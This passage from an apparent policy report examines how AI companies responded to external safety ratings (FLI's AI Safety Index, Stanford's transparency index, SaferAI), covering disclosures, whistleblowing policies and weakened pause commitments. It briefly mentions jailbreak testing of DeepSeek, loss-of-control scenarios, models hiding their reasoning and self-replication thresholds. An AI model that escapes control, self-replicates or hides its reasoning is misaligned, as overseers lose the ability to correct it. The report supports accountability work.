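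Mistral could have made a better objection, though reporters didn't print one like it. It had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, while Alibaba Cloud had signed neither, yet Alibaba got a D- for safety frameworks and Mistral got an F. FLI says reviewers gave Alibaba and Z.ai some credit for having dedicated safety teams. FLI's survey asks about safety teams, so Mistral could have described its own there, if it has one. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads FLI, told AFP, "We reached out many, many times," so a lost e-mail is unlikely to explain why Mistral didn't respond.

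Mistral was also new to the Index, while the other eight companies had been through at least one edition with almost the same questions. A newcomer might expect to do badly the first time, but it would have less excuse in the next edition.

### Can an advocate grade fairly?

The companies' printed replies don't accuse FLI of bias, but Axios raised the issue in its own reporting. It noted that FLI has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that the panel includes prominent researchers who share FLI's concerns, naming Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj.

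The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answers such doubts mainly by saying that its panellists have no conflicts of interest, though it doesn't define a conflict. It also says they volunteered. Not being paid removes one kind of conflict, but people who volunteer to grade AI companies on safety probably care more about the subject than most. Krueger started the Center for AI Safety's public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and FLI grades companies partly on how they lobby over regulation. Because FLI doesn't publish individual grades, outsiders can't check whether the campaigners on the panel graded more harshly than the others.

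Three of the companies would have trouble arguing that it is alarmist to worry about extinction, because Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the statement that Krueger started. They can still argue that the panel misjudged their work. Meta and Mistral, whose leaders have often played down the risk of extinction, could call such worries alarmist more consistently.

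FLI probably has more influence on the results than any panellist, because it chooses the questions. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could take every precaution that FLI recommends and still oppose a ban. The item seems to have had little effect, though. Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader who had signed, and Z.ai got a D for information sharing, while Anthropic, where only six staff members had signed, got a B+.

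The existential safety domain matters more. It covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, which FLI says leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address. It makes up a sixth of the overall grade, and in 2026 it had the lowest grades of any domain, with no company scoring above a D+. Leaving it out and averaging the other five domains would raise Anthropic from a C+ to a B- and OpenAI from a C to a C+. Google DeepMind would stay at a C, and Mistral would still fail and come last. FLI's priorities therefore lower the grades somewhat, but they don't change the order at the top or which company comes last.

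Kachwala notes that Elon Musk supported FLI early on, yet his company xAI fell from a D to an F in July 2026, so loyalty to a donor doesn't explain the grades either.

FLI's publicity makes its grades easier to doubt. Hardin (2025) announced the July 2025 edition for FLI under the headline *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. In the release for the 2026 edition, Tegmark said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". He may be right, but a company can quote that line to suggest that FLI had made up its mind before the panel saw any evidence.

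### Mistakes a company could ask FLI to correct

A company doesn't have to attack the method or the rater to contest a grade. It can point to an error. The July 2026 report from the Future of Life Institute has several that the companies concerned could have raised:

- FLI gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C in its tables and a C+ in the text beneath one of them. OpenAI's score was 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. The difference decides whether OpenAI tied with Anthropic.
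- On BBQ, a test of social bias, FLI prints a score of 0.00 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It then gives the model an average of 0.87 across five tests, which is only possible if it left BBQ out. A true zero would have made the average 0.70, so the zero is probably a missing result.
- FLI gives the same model an AIR-Bench average of 0.77, although its scores in the four categories run from 0.81 to 0.85. An average can't be lower than every score that goes into it.
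- Under Alibaba Cloud, FLI appears to list detailed survey answers about emergency drills and withdrawing models. Alibaba never returned the survey, and the answers match Z.ai's.

These errors probably didn't change any grade much. Panellists weigh dozens of facts, and Google DeepMind's C in current harms also reflects the lawsuits. The Alibaba entry could matter more, because a panellist may have credited the company for emergency planning that it never claimed to do. That would also have widened the gap between Alibaba and Mistral, since FLI's sheets list no such planning for Mistral.

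In its accounts of its method and limitations, FLI does not mention changing any grade after a company complained. The Stanford-led team behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index lets companies challenge their scores in a rebuttal stage before publication.

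## Did companies disclose more once their transparency was scored?

Companies disclosed much more after the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, mostly because the Stanford-led team behind it wrote to ask them to. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. The scores overstate both changes, because about a third of the rise has other explanations and most of the fall came from a change in which companies the team scored.

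Getting developers to share more was the aim from the start, as Stanford CRFM explained in 2023.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest and lowest | 54 and 12 | 85 and 33 | 95 and 14 |
| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 reworked, 9 unchanged |
| Who gathered the evidence | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

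The average score for 2025 was 40.69. Stanford CRFM rounds it to 41 on the index's website, while Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives 40.

Each indicator is a yes-or-no question about what a developer discloses on its flagship model, such as how much energy it used in training or what it pays the people who label its data. In 2023 the team searched companies' public documents for the answers, scored the companies, and gave them two weeks to object. In 2024 it asked the companies to answer all 100 questions themselves (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Companies then spent several weeks contesting their scores by e-mail and video call, and could gain a point by publishing new information.

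This rebuttal stage raised scores by almost ten points on average in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that sells language models to businesses, gained 19 points. A few of the changes came from the Index team applying its criteria more consistently, but a published score still depends partly on how much work a company did after seeing its first score.

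### What made up the rise from 37 to 58

The 2024 edition used the same indicators and the same standard for awarding a point, but it scored a different set of developers. Cohere and Inflection declined to take part, and six developers joined. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, while the overall average rose by 21. The two-point gap is mainly due to Cohere and Inflection dropping out, since they had scored below the others in 2023. The six newcomers made almost no difference, because they averaged 57.5 and the other eight averaged about 58.

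The gains were also uneven. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75 and OpenAI's from 48 to 49, as Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months*. Amazon gained 29 points and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, gained 32. Together with AI21 Labs, they accounted for nearly three quarters of the eight developers' total gain.

Hugging Face's 2023 and 2024 scores aren't directly comparable because they cover different models from different research collaborations. Only AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI had the same model scored in both years. Of those, only AI21 Labs improved much, while Meta gained six points.

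Better searching probably explains some of the rise. A researcher searching a company's website, papers and terms of service will miss things that the company's own staff could find quickly. In the 2025 edition, the team searched by hand and also ran an AI agent for the six companies that sent no report. On average, the agent found relevant information that the people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. Not every find was worth a point, but companies probably got some of their zeros in 2023 for information that was already on the web.

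The new method could also lower a company's score. In 2023 the researchers sometimes found evidence in a company's documents that the company hadn't thought would count. In 2024 they relied on the company's report and gave a zero for anything it left out.

Roughly two thirds of the rise came from information that companies had never published before. The team marked every answer that contained something new. On average, a developer gave new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score. Without those points, the 2024 average would have been about 44. The two-thirds figure is rough because the 14.2 is an average over all fourteen developers, including the six with no earlier score. The remaining seven points come from changes in which companies were scored, better searching, newer models and whatever companies had published on their own initiative since October. The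 published averages don't show how much each of these contributed.

### Why the new information is the clearest effect

These disclosures are probably the best evidence that an external safety rating has ever changed what companies do. When a company rewrites a policy, it may have several reasons and rarely says which one mattered. Here, the index team asked a specific question and the company answered it with previously unpublished information, in a document written for the team, so the index clearly prompted the answer.

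The fourteen developers supplied 233 such pieces of information. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed that it trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, causing 207 tonnes of carbon emissions. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, which the team had already scored in 2023. Developers satisfied 17% of the indicators on computing power in the first edition and 51% in the second.

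Other answers added less. The largest share of the new information was about the workers who create and label training data, but much of it was companies saying that they hadn't used outside workers. OpenAI added only that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool wasn't accurate enough.

The index was not the only reason developers disclosed more. Some told the team that they took part because customers had been asking for this kind of information. Disclosure improved least where it matters most for safety. Seven of the eight developers gained no points on the indicators about mitigations, the steps a developer takes to reduce a model's risks. Twelve of the fourteen developers described their model's risks, but only four earned the point for evaluating deliberate misuse.

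It's also unclear whether the 2023 scores had any effect apart from that of the 2024 request for a report. Bommasani and colleagues borrowed a comparison from research on face recognition. In 2017, researchers found that three companies' systems performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, those companies had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two companies outside the original audit had gaps about as large as the first three had started with, so the three had apparently responded to the audit.

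The transparency index shows no such contrast. The newcomers of 2024 had no earlier grade to respond to, yet they scored within a point of the developers that the team had scored before. They may have read the first edition and acted on it. A simpler explanation is that the request for a report prompted most of the new disclosure, since both groups received one. The two groups differed slightly, though. Three of the six newcomers released the weights of their flagship model, compared with three of the other eight developers, and developers that release weights tend to score higher.

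### Why the average fell again

The table shows the nine companies that the team scored in both 2024 and 2025, with their 2023 scores where they have one.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | The Stanford-led team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Google |
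| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | The Stanford-led team |

The average score of these nine companies fell six points, from 55 to 49, while the headline average fell 17. Most of the difference comes from the companies that left and joined. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged 63, and one of them, the Hugging Face group, had the top score of 85. The four that joined were Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, and they averaged less than 22. Among the nine, IBM and Writer rose sharply, while the other seven lost an average of nearly 15 points.

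The indicators changed as well. In 2024 a developer could earn a point for a capability description as vague as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for in the later stages of training. A developer that claimed outsiders could repeat its safety tests now had to publish the code and prompts. Some indicators became easier to meet, such as those on data, where developers had to name only the five largest sources of each kind. Only nine indicators stayed the same, so nobody can work out how many points a company that disclosed as much as before lost because of the changes.

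Fewer companies cooperated in 2025. In 2024 the team contacted 19 companies and received 14 reports. In 2025 it contacted 23 and received seven. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the team that it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another that its staff were too busy.

The team itself wrote reports for six companies it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both written their own the year before. Reports written by companies scored 54 on average, and those written by the team scored 25. Part of the gap exists because only a company can disclose information that isn't public yet. But the companies that sent nothing also seem to be less open in general. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that the team could check without the companies' help, such as whether a developer publishes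 a log of changes to its model. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

Some companies cooperated without writing a report. Anthropic discussed its scores with the team at length during the rebuttal stage, and it lost only five points. Mistral lost 37, the largest fall of any company, but its model had also changed. In 2024 it had put forward Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. In 2025 the team assessed Medium 3, which is closed, and Mistral scored zero for disclosure of the data, labour and computing power behind it.

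Companies also seem to treat raters differently. In 2025, Meta sent the Stanford-led team a report but returned neither of FLI's surveys, while Z.ai answered both surveys but did not reply to the Stanford-led team.

Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports in both 2024 and 2025, yet their scores fell by 29 and 14 points respectively. Harder questions may explain some of the drop, but both companies also withheld information they had once published. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta had disclosed the type and number of chips behind Llama 2, but it gave only the type for Llama 4 and published no technical report. Even AI21 Labs, which still scored well, stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and emissions involved in training and instead referred to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes.

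Companies also became more willing to say that they were withholding information. Anthropic said on 27 indicators that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, such as its argument that exact figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models.

Bommasani and colleagues had already written, in the 2024 paper that reported the rise, that transparency in the industry had been declining for several years and was unlikely to recover soon.

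The index prompted one new disclosure in 2025 that bears directly on safety. Eight of the thirteen companies now describe how they protect their models' weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues say some did so for the first time because of the index. An earlier study found that, of sixteen companies whose voluntary commitments to the White House included protecting weights, eleven had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they were keeping that commitment.

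### Is transparency a matter of choice?

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, including the cost, which it put at about $10 million. It is also the only company that gives outsiders such as auditors access to its training data. Almost every answer in its report follows the format of the sample answers that the index's team sent out, so the index shaped what IBM published.

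The Stanford team concludes from the spread of scores that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. One company scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so a pressure that acts equally on all of them can't be decisive. This seems right, but incentives can also differ between companies, and the team's own figures suggest that they do.

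The four companies that sell their models mainly to businesses averaged 68 on transparency. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged about 22. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safety tests. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy, and a high score supports that claim. IBM probably also gives rivals less useful information by publishing its figures than Google would, because a $10 million model doesn't compete with the most advanced ones.

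Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because large companies want to avoid ranking near the bottom but gain little from ranking first. If so, the index can push a large company to a middling score but won't push it much further.

The team discloses its own ties to the industry. The Stanford centres that house the index have partnerships with IBM and Google, and Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says that it finalised the scores before he left and that the partnerships did not influence them. Google's score of 41 doesn't suggest favouritism.

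The EU's AI Act could change the incentives for every company at once by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data. The team aligned its 2025 indicators with the official template for that summary and expects scores to rise in the next edition as a result. Such a rise would be weak evidence that the index itself influences companies.

### Objections and replies

Mistral's complaint that FLI's ratings penalise companies for releasing their models applies little to the transparency index. Developers that release their weights have scored higher on average than closed developers in every edition. The index includes questions about how people use a model, which are harder for these developers to answer because they can't see what happens on users' own machines. They still did as well as closed developers on that part of the 2024 index. Since 2025, a developer that lacks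 a piece of information can also earn the point by saying so and naming who has it.

Letting people download a model can make a company look more transparent than it is. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all did this with the models that were scored in 2025, but the companies averaged only 30 because they disclosed little about how they had built or tested those models.

Companies raised other objections with the team directly. Some asked it to mark certain indicators "Not Applicable" because of the kind of business they run. The index's yes-or-no scoring didn't allow this, which Bommasani and colleagues list as a limitation. Others feared lawsuits over training data or the loss of trade secrets. In some cases nobody at the company had the information, or lawyers, engineers and executives would have had to agree to publish it.

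The team addressed some of these objections by narrowing its questions in 2025. It is less sympathetic to the argument that disclosure weakens security. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google, which withhold other information for security reasons, both described how they protect their models' weights.

A more basic criticism is that disclosure can replace better conduct. Bommasani and colleagues raise this themselves, citing earlier critics who argue that companies can publish the easy things, game the score and use their openness to deflect harder questions. They agree that transparency isn't enough, but argue that it helps when outside experts, auditors and the people affected can act on what they learn.

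The team's rules leave companies some room to game their scores. Companies that write a report choose which model counts as their flagship, so one could submit its most transparent model instead of its most important. The team gives guidance but says it can't check the choice. In the first two editions, it also tended to round up when an answer deserved half a point.

The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. One company that declined to take part that year objected that this type of transparency isn't appropriate for such companies.

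## Which safety policies changed after raters criticised them?

Of the policies that raters criticised in 2025, Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the most likely to have changed because a rater asked. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) urged Anthropic to publish the policy. The company had done so by the following spring, though it was also under pressure from a California law. FLI made 19 requests to individual companies that July, and a year later the companies had met three of them.

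### Whistleblowing policies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy before FLI had graded any company. Judging by its file name, the copy that FLI links to dates from October 2024, and the first AI Safety Index appeared that December. FLI credited the press, writing that OpenAI had published the policy only after news reports revealed the company's highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. OpenAI was also under pressure from the resignations of safety staff, a public dispute over equity clawback clauses, and a "Right-to-Warn" movement that called for stronger whistleblower rights in June 2024.

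The other companies had disclosed much less than OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed only partial disclosures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in a table of what each company had made public by mid-2025. Anthropic's safety framework contained a commitment on whistleblowing, and Google's group-wide code of conduct covered DeepMind's staff. Meta had published its harassment policy and a reporting line, but not the whistleblowing policy that its code of conduct mentions. xAI had described its policy only in its survey answers, and Z.ai and DeepSeek had disclosed nothing. FLI then advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in identical words, to publish a full policy "to match OpenAI's transparency standard".

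Anthropic was the only company to change its policy after the criticism. In the survey it returned in October 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it planned to share more in the near future, and FLI listed this promise as progress in December. By June 2026 Anthropic had published a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework and protecting the people who report them. FLI gives two dates for the version it assessed, February and 24 March 2026. The policy concentrates on the company's own safety framework, and FLI gave its scope 7 out of 10, compared with 10 for OpenAI's broader policy.

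Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy after promising to do so in answer to a question from FLI. That promise is the closest link between a rater and a policy change in any of the five cases. But Anthropic had other reasons to publish. In September 2025 it had endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and to update them monthly on what happens to a report. The EU's code of practice suggests publishing the policy online as one way of making it available to staff. Anthropic had also committed to a reporting process in its framework before FLI asked, so it may have published a document that it already had or was already writing.

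FLI also scores the quality of each policy out of 10, but these scores are a poor guide to what companies changed. Anthropic's score rose from 4.7 to 5.7 between December 2025 and July 2026, but only about a quarter of a point came from making its policy accessible, one of 29 items on FLI's list. Google's score rose from 4.9 to 5.6 over the same period, although Google had told FLI that nothing had changed. Scores for anonymous two-way reporting dropped from 10 to 0 at OpenAI, Google and Meta at the same time. FLI probably changed how it scored that item, since it is less likely that all three companies closed their anonymous channels within a few months.

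OpenAI may have changed its whistleblowing policy in response to FLI's checklist. In December 2025 FLI gave the company 0 on two items, acknowledging a report within seven days and reporting back within three months. OpenAI revised the policy on 12 January 2026, and in July FLI gave it 10 on both. However, FLI based the checklist on international standards, including the EU's whistleblowing directive, so OpenAI could have taken the deadlines from those standards instead.

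Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still had no public whistleblowing policy in June 2026. After its first request, FLI left whistleblowing out of its advice to Google DeepMind and xAI in the next two editions, but it kept asking Meta.

FLI had cited OpenAI as the standard in 2025, but a year later its reviewers found that OpenAI's record was inconsistent with its policy. They pointed to its dismissal of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT. OpenAI said the dismissal was for sexual discrimination. The reviewers also criticised Meta for its non-disparagement agreement with its former director Sarah Wynn-Williams. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting her memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

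### xAI's safety framework

xAI issued a draft of its safety framework in February 2025. Commitment trackers reported that year that it had missed a deadline for the framework, and in July FLI asked it to bring the draft up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. xAI published the finished document, its Risk Management Framework, on 20 August, about five weeks after FLI's request.

xAI could have finished a nearly complete draft in five weeks, but that is a short time for a rewrite begun only after FLI complained. xAI probably finished the document because it had already missed its deadline, rather than because of FLI's criticism. The trackers may have helped by making the delay public. FLI listed the document as progress in December 2025 but didn't say why xAI had finished it.

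In the finished framework, xAI added numerical thresholds for a few risks and said it intended to publish its benchmark results, its record of following the framework and information on its internal use of AI. The framework did not match those that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had named as models. FLI wrote in December 2025 that it covered too few risks and didn't explain what xAI would do if a model crossed a threshold. FLI's panel gave xAI a D+ for safety frameworks both in July 2025, when xAI had only the draft, and in December, when it had the final version.

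The grade then fell to a D in July 2026, although xAI hadn't changed the document. The panel noted that nobody at xAI held defined authority to make decisions under the framework, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all updated their frameworks in April 2026, so xAI's may also have been marked down by comparison, even though FLI grades on an absolute scale.

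The cause of another change at xAI is much clearer. In 2025, somebody twice made unauthorised changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape how a model behaves, of xAI's chatbot Grok. One change led to political censorship and the other to racially charged statements. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts and promising to keep them up to date. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades companies on this kind of disclosure, but it attributes xAI's decision to the incidents. When FLI stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, xAI had not updated the prompts since December.

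### Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was late with its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, which drew protests. That July, the Future of Life Institute asked Google DeepMind to change what it published about its models, not how soon it published. The institute wanted test results for models without their safety guardrails, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look less capable than it is. It also wanted Google DeepMind to invest more in outside testing and say more about it.

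Google DeepMind probably tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which are not trained to refuse requests. The Future of Life Institute wrote in July 2026 that the three leading companies, including Google DeepMind, record such tests. Google DeepMind has explained its arrangements for outside testing in two company surveys, but reviewers objected that it pays its testers and has "no formal audit". They also found its model cards slightly less detailed than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

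The panel's grade for Google DeepMind's risk assessment rose from a C- in July 2025 to a C+ in December, when it judged the company on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The higher grade doesn't show that Google published its documentation any faster, because none of FLI's indicators measures how long after a release a company does so. A company could take months and still get a good grade if it published before FLI stopped collecting evidence. Google can also limit how much documentation it has to publish by deciding which models count as new, as it did with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

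The law may have done more than the protests or FLI to improve the content of Google's safety documentation. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to give the AI Office a report on each model's safety, with their evaluations and reasons for going ahead, and California's SB 53 requires a transparency report. Both would push Google towards fuller documentation even if no outside group rated it.

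### Meta's new framework and its rise to fourth place

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) praised Meta for having "formalized and published" its safety framework. But FLI's evidence for the same edition lists that framework, version 1.1, in its recap of the previous summer's findings. Meta had therefore published it before FLI gave its July 2025 advice, and FLI had already graded it.

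Meta made substantive changes to its safety policy on 7 April 2026, when it published a second version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. This version adds loss of control as a category of risk, with two scenarios in which critical control mechanisms fail. Meta promises to publish a report with every major release, covering its risk assessment, test results and reasons for deploying the model. It also promises a public specification of how each model should behave, but hadn't published one by June 2026. The new version drops the first version's pause commitment.

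Some of these additions loosely match FLI's December advice to Meta, which included improving its risk assessments and clarifying who makes decisions about safeguards. In July 2026 the panel still complained that Meta didn't disclose its thresholds and that its board had no power over deployment decisions. FLI had also urged Meta to be more careful about releasing model weights, and Meta's next flagship was closed. But Mark Zuckerberg had written in July 2025, five months before FLI's advice, that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source.

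Meta probably based part of its framework on California's SB 53. Meta says it is developing rules for reporting any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety arising from catastrophic risk", and SB 53 protects employees who report a danger that the law describes in almost the same words. The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller frameworks of several companies to approaching deadlines in US and EU law, and the panel noticed that Meta's attitude to advanced AI risks had shifted after a change of leadership.

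Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in July 2026 because the two companies just ahead of it scored lower, not because of its new framework. Between December and July, xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and Z.ai from 1.12 to 0.88, so Meta would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10.

Meta's score rose by 0.22 points to 1.32, just above the 1.3 needed for a D+. Little of that increase came directly from the framework. Meta's grade in the safety frameworks domain went from a D+ to a C-, which can account for at most about 0.06 points. Meta also gained a little in risk assessment and governance, but scored lower in current harms. It gained most in information sharing, the domain that counts FLI's survey. Answering that survey was the only thing Meta did that FLI had explicitly asked for.

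### Z.ai's plan for controlling advanced AI

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited Z.ai's work on a strategy for controlling highly advanced AI as a promising sign. By the next edition of FLI's ratings, Z.ai reported having only an internal, unpublished strategy. FLI's panel gave the company an F for existential safety in both editions.

Z.ai may well have an internal strategy, but nobody outside the company can tell how detailed it is. In the 2026 survey, the company agreed that AI models should reason in ways people can understand, and that developers should avoid training that teaches a model to hide its reasoning. These principles are sensible, but they don't explain what Z.ai would do if a model stopped obeying instructions.

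In July 2025, FLI also asked Z.ai to publish the safety framework it had promised at the Seoul summit. A year later, Z.ai still had no framework. It had signed Chinese industry commitments on AI safety, which earned it a little credit, though one reviewer called such commitments "generic".

Z.ai may reasonably have been unsure how much deference the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted. In December FLI praised its willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency. In July FLI criticised it for deferring entirely to government guidance, which FLI called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The two comments are about different things, and both can be right. FLI repeated the July criticism word for word for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, so it wasn't based on anything particular to Z.ai.

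China's government also wants companies to prevent loss of control, but has so far said so only in non-binding guidance. FLI notes that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with regulators through other channels. If so, a public plan might bring Z.ai little benefit at home.

Publishing a plan wouldn't necessarily set Z.ai apart from its competitors either, since none of them has published one that satisfied the panel. In July 2025 FLI asked every company for a first concrete plan for controlling the AI it hopes to build, "however imperfect". A year later reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher only because of their research and support for outside researchers.

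### How many of FLI's requests did companies meet?

The table counts a request from July 2025 as met if, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the company had by July 2026 done what was asked. A request is partly met if the company moved in that direction but FLI still found an important part missing.

| Company | Met | Partly met | Not met | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish whistleblowing policy | Explain how each test relates to a risk | – | – |
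| OpenAI | – | Keep nonprofit governance strong | – | Rebuild safety teams |
| Google DeepMind | Publish test results for models without guardrails | Do more outside testing and be more open about it | Publish whistleblowing policy; coordinate safety staff with Google's policy team | – |
| xAI | – | Expand risk assessment; strengthen safety framework | Publish whistleblowing policy | – |
| Meta | Expand risk assessment | – | Publish whistleblowing policy | Invest more in safety research |
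| Z.ai | – | – | Publish safety framework; expand risk assessment | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | Publish safety framework; expand risk assessment | Fix vulnerability to jailbreaks |
| **Total** | **3** | **5** | **8** | **3** |

The request to all seven companies for a plan to control advanced AI would be a ninth failure.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The request to Meta on risk assessment counts as met because the panel credited the company with more internal and outside testing, although it left out tests for manipulation. Anthropic now promises a report every three to six months explaining how its models could cause harm and what its tests found. This mostly meets FLI's request, but a reviewer complained that companies don't discuss how they choose which risks to test for.

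OpenAI's nonprofit kept control when the company restructured in October 2025, and it still houses the committee that oversees safety. But the for-profit company beneath it became a public benefit corporation, which critics had warned would weaken that control. FLI deserves little credit for the nonprofit keeping control, because OpenAI had already abandoned its plan to end that control in May 2025, two months before FLI's request. It did so after a campaign that asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene.

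Three cases are unclear because nobody publishes the figures needed to judge them. OpenAI doesn't give a headcount for its safety teams. FLI counts Meta's safety papers but doesn't know how much the company spends on research. For DeepSeek, FLI had used a Cisco test of how easily automated attacks could get around a model's safeguards, but it dropped the test in the next edition because it couldn't repeat it on newer models.

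Whether companies met a request also depended on what FLI asked for. Of the three requests they met, two were to publish something and the third was to run more tests and report them. Companies fully met none of the three requests about safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's failure to coordinate with Google's policy team is perhaps the least surprising, because coordinating would have required one part of a very large company to restrain another. In 2026 the panel still found a gap between what Demis Hassabis says about AI risk and how Google behaves politically.

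Doing as FLI asked did little to raise a company's score. Anthropic met one of FLI's two requests to it and most of the other, and its overall score rose by 0.02 over the year. Z.ai met neither of the two it received, and its score rose by 0.26. The average for the seven companies rose from 1.40 to 1.47. A company that wanted a better grade could not easily have told from these scores which of FLI's requests to take seriously.

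### Which changes can raters claim?

In its lists of progress, FLI doesn't report any company saying that it acted because of the Index. FLI would have had good reason to include such a statement, as evidence that the Index works. But companies may prefer not to say that a critic persuaded them, so the lack of such statements doesn't prove that the ratings had no effect.

| Case | What raters or trackers wanted | What the company did | Other pressure | Verdict |
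|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policies | Full publication by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Anthropic published by March 2026; the others did not | SB 53, the EU code, Anthropic's earlier commitment | Anthropic: change that fits but has other explanations. Others: no change |
| xAI's safety framework | A finished and stronger document | Published it in August 2025 | xAI had already missed a deadline | Change that fits but has other explanations |
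| Google's documentation | Prompt publication and fuller test results | Probably gave fuller results | Protests, SB 53, the EU code | Content: change that fits but has other explanations. Speed: no change shown |
| Meta's safety framework | Better risk assessment and clearer authority | Published a fuller version in April 2026 | SB 53, new leadership | Change that fits but has other explanations |
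| Z.ai's plan for advanced AI | A published plan and safety framework | Reported an internal strategy | Non-binding Chinese guidance | No change in public |

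## Why were pause commitments weakened while raters were grading them?

In October 2024 SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because the company had made its safety framework vaguer. Sixteen months later Anthropic withdrew its promise that, whatever its competitors did, it would hold back any model it couldn't make safe. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped their pause commitments. Anthropic didn't mention ratings when it explained its decision, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) then raised its grade for Anthropic's framework. These events are the best evidence that raters have little influence over the promises they grade.

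### SaferAI's downgrade

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, came out in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and promised to move up a level when a model became capable enough to need it. SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024 and gave the policy 2.2, which it called "moderate". This was the highest score among the six companies, and xAI got zero. Anthropic replaced that version on 15 October, and SaferAI lowered the score to 1.9. If SaferAI's bands were each one point wide, Anthropic had dropped from "moderate" to "weak", the label OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had.

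SaferAI's main example was the threshold for dangerous autonomy. In version 1.0 of the policy, a model reached ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at half of a set of tasks. In version 2.0, the model had to be able to replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or speed up AI progress dramatically. SaferAI also complained that Anthropic now described what its safeguards should achieve instead of listing them. It had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience.

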